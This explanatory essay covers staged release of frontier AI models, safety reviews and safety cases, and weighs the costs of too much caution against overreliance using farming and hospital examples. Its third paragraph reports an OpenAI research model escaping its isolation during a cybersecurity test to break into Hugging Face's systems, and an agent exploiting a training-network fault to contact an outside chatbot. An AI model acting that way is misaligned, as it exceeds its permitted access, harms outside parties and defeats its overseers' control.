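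AI companies have started to develop and release their own models in stages. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, lists commitments to evaluate models before and after release, and to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages: research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and the model's behavior during staff use helps OpenAI decide whether to release it. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

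Each stage exposes the model to something new. During research, it runs in an isolated environment. When staff start using it, it gains access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code, which the company describes as a major change in risk. Public release brings many more kinds of users, including some who want to cause harm. Good behavior in isolation is therefore limited evidence of how the model will behave at the next stage, and OpenAI adds further tests and monitoring at each step.

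Even the first stage has produced failures. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got around its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. On September 20 a different agent used a fault in the training network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes mistakes easier to contain, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order, and the system can't undo what a model has already done elsewhere.

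OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, as companies do in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company is still working towards full safety cases, and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, a safety case that puts a risk at one in a billion supports that figure only if the chance that the case is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is, is also around one in a billion.

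### What does caution cost?

Article 14 warns overseers about relying on AI too much, but people can also rely on it too little. If the AI's 95% is right, sowing everywhere would gain the cooperative $85,000 on average and the trial would gain $18,500, so sowing everywhere would be better by $66,500. If the AI is right only half the time, sowing everywhere would lose $50,000 on average and the trial would gain $5,000, so the trial would be better by $55,000. If there is a 60% chance that the calibration transfers, sowing everywhere is better by about $18,000 on average.

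Whether the trial is worth that cost depends on how much the cooperative can afford to lose. If a $200,000 loss would bankrupt it, the trial is clearly the better choice. A large company making hundreds of similar decisions would give up a lot of money by being this cautious every time, provided the AI's errors were independent. But if one mistaken assumption lay behind all the AI's advice, the company could lose on most of the decisions at once.

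When an AI recommends an effective treatment for a new disease, patients may die while doctors wait for better evidence. A short trial limits these deaths, but a trial that takes years may lead to more deaths than it prevents. Competition can also make caution harder. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals, and that common rules would reduce this problem. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a laboratory would show that it had met the standard.

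The harm from too much caution is harder to notice, because a hospital that rejects good advice may never know what it missed, while one that follows bad advice will probably find out. Hospitals could record the AI's advice in every case, including those where doctors overruled it, and compare it with what happened later. When doctors decide not to operate, the outcome can test a prediction that the patient would get worse without surgery, but it can't show whether surgery would have succeeded.
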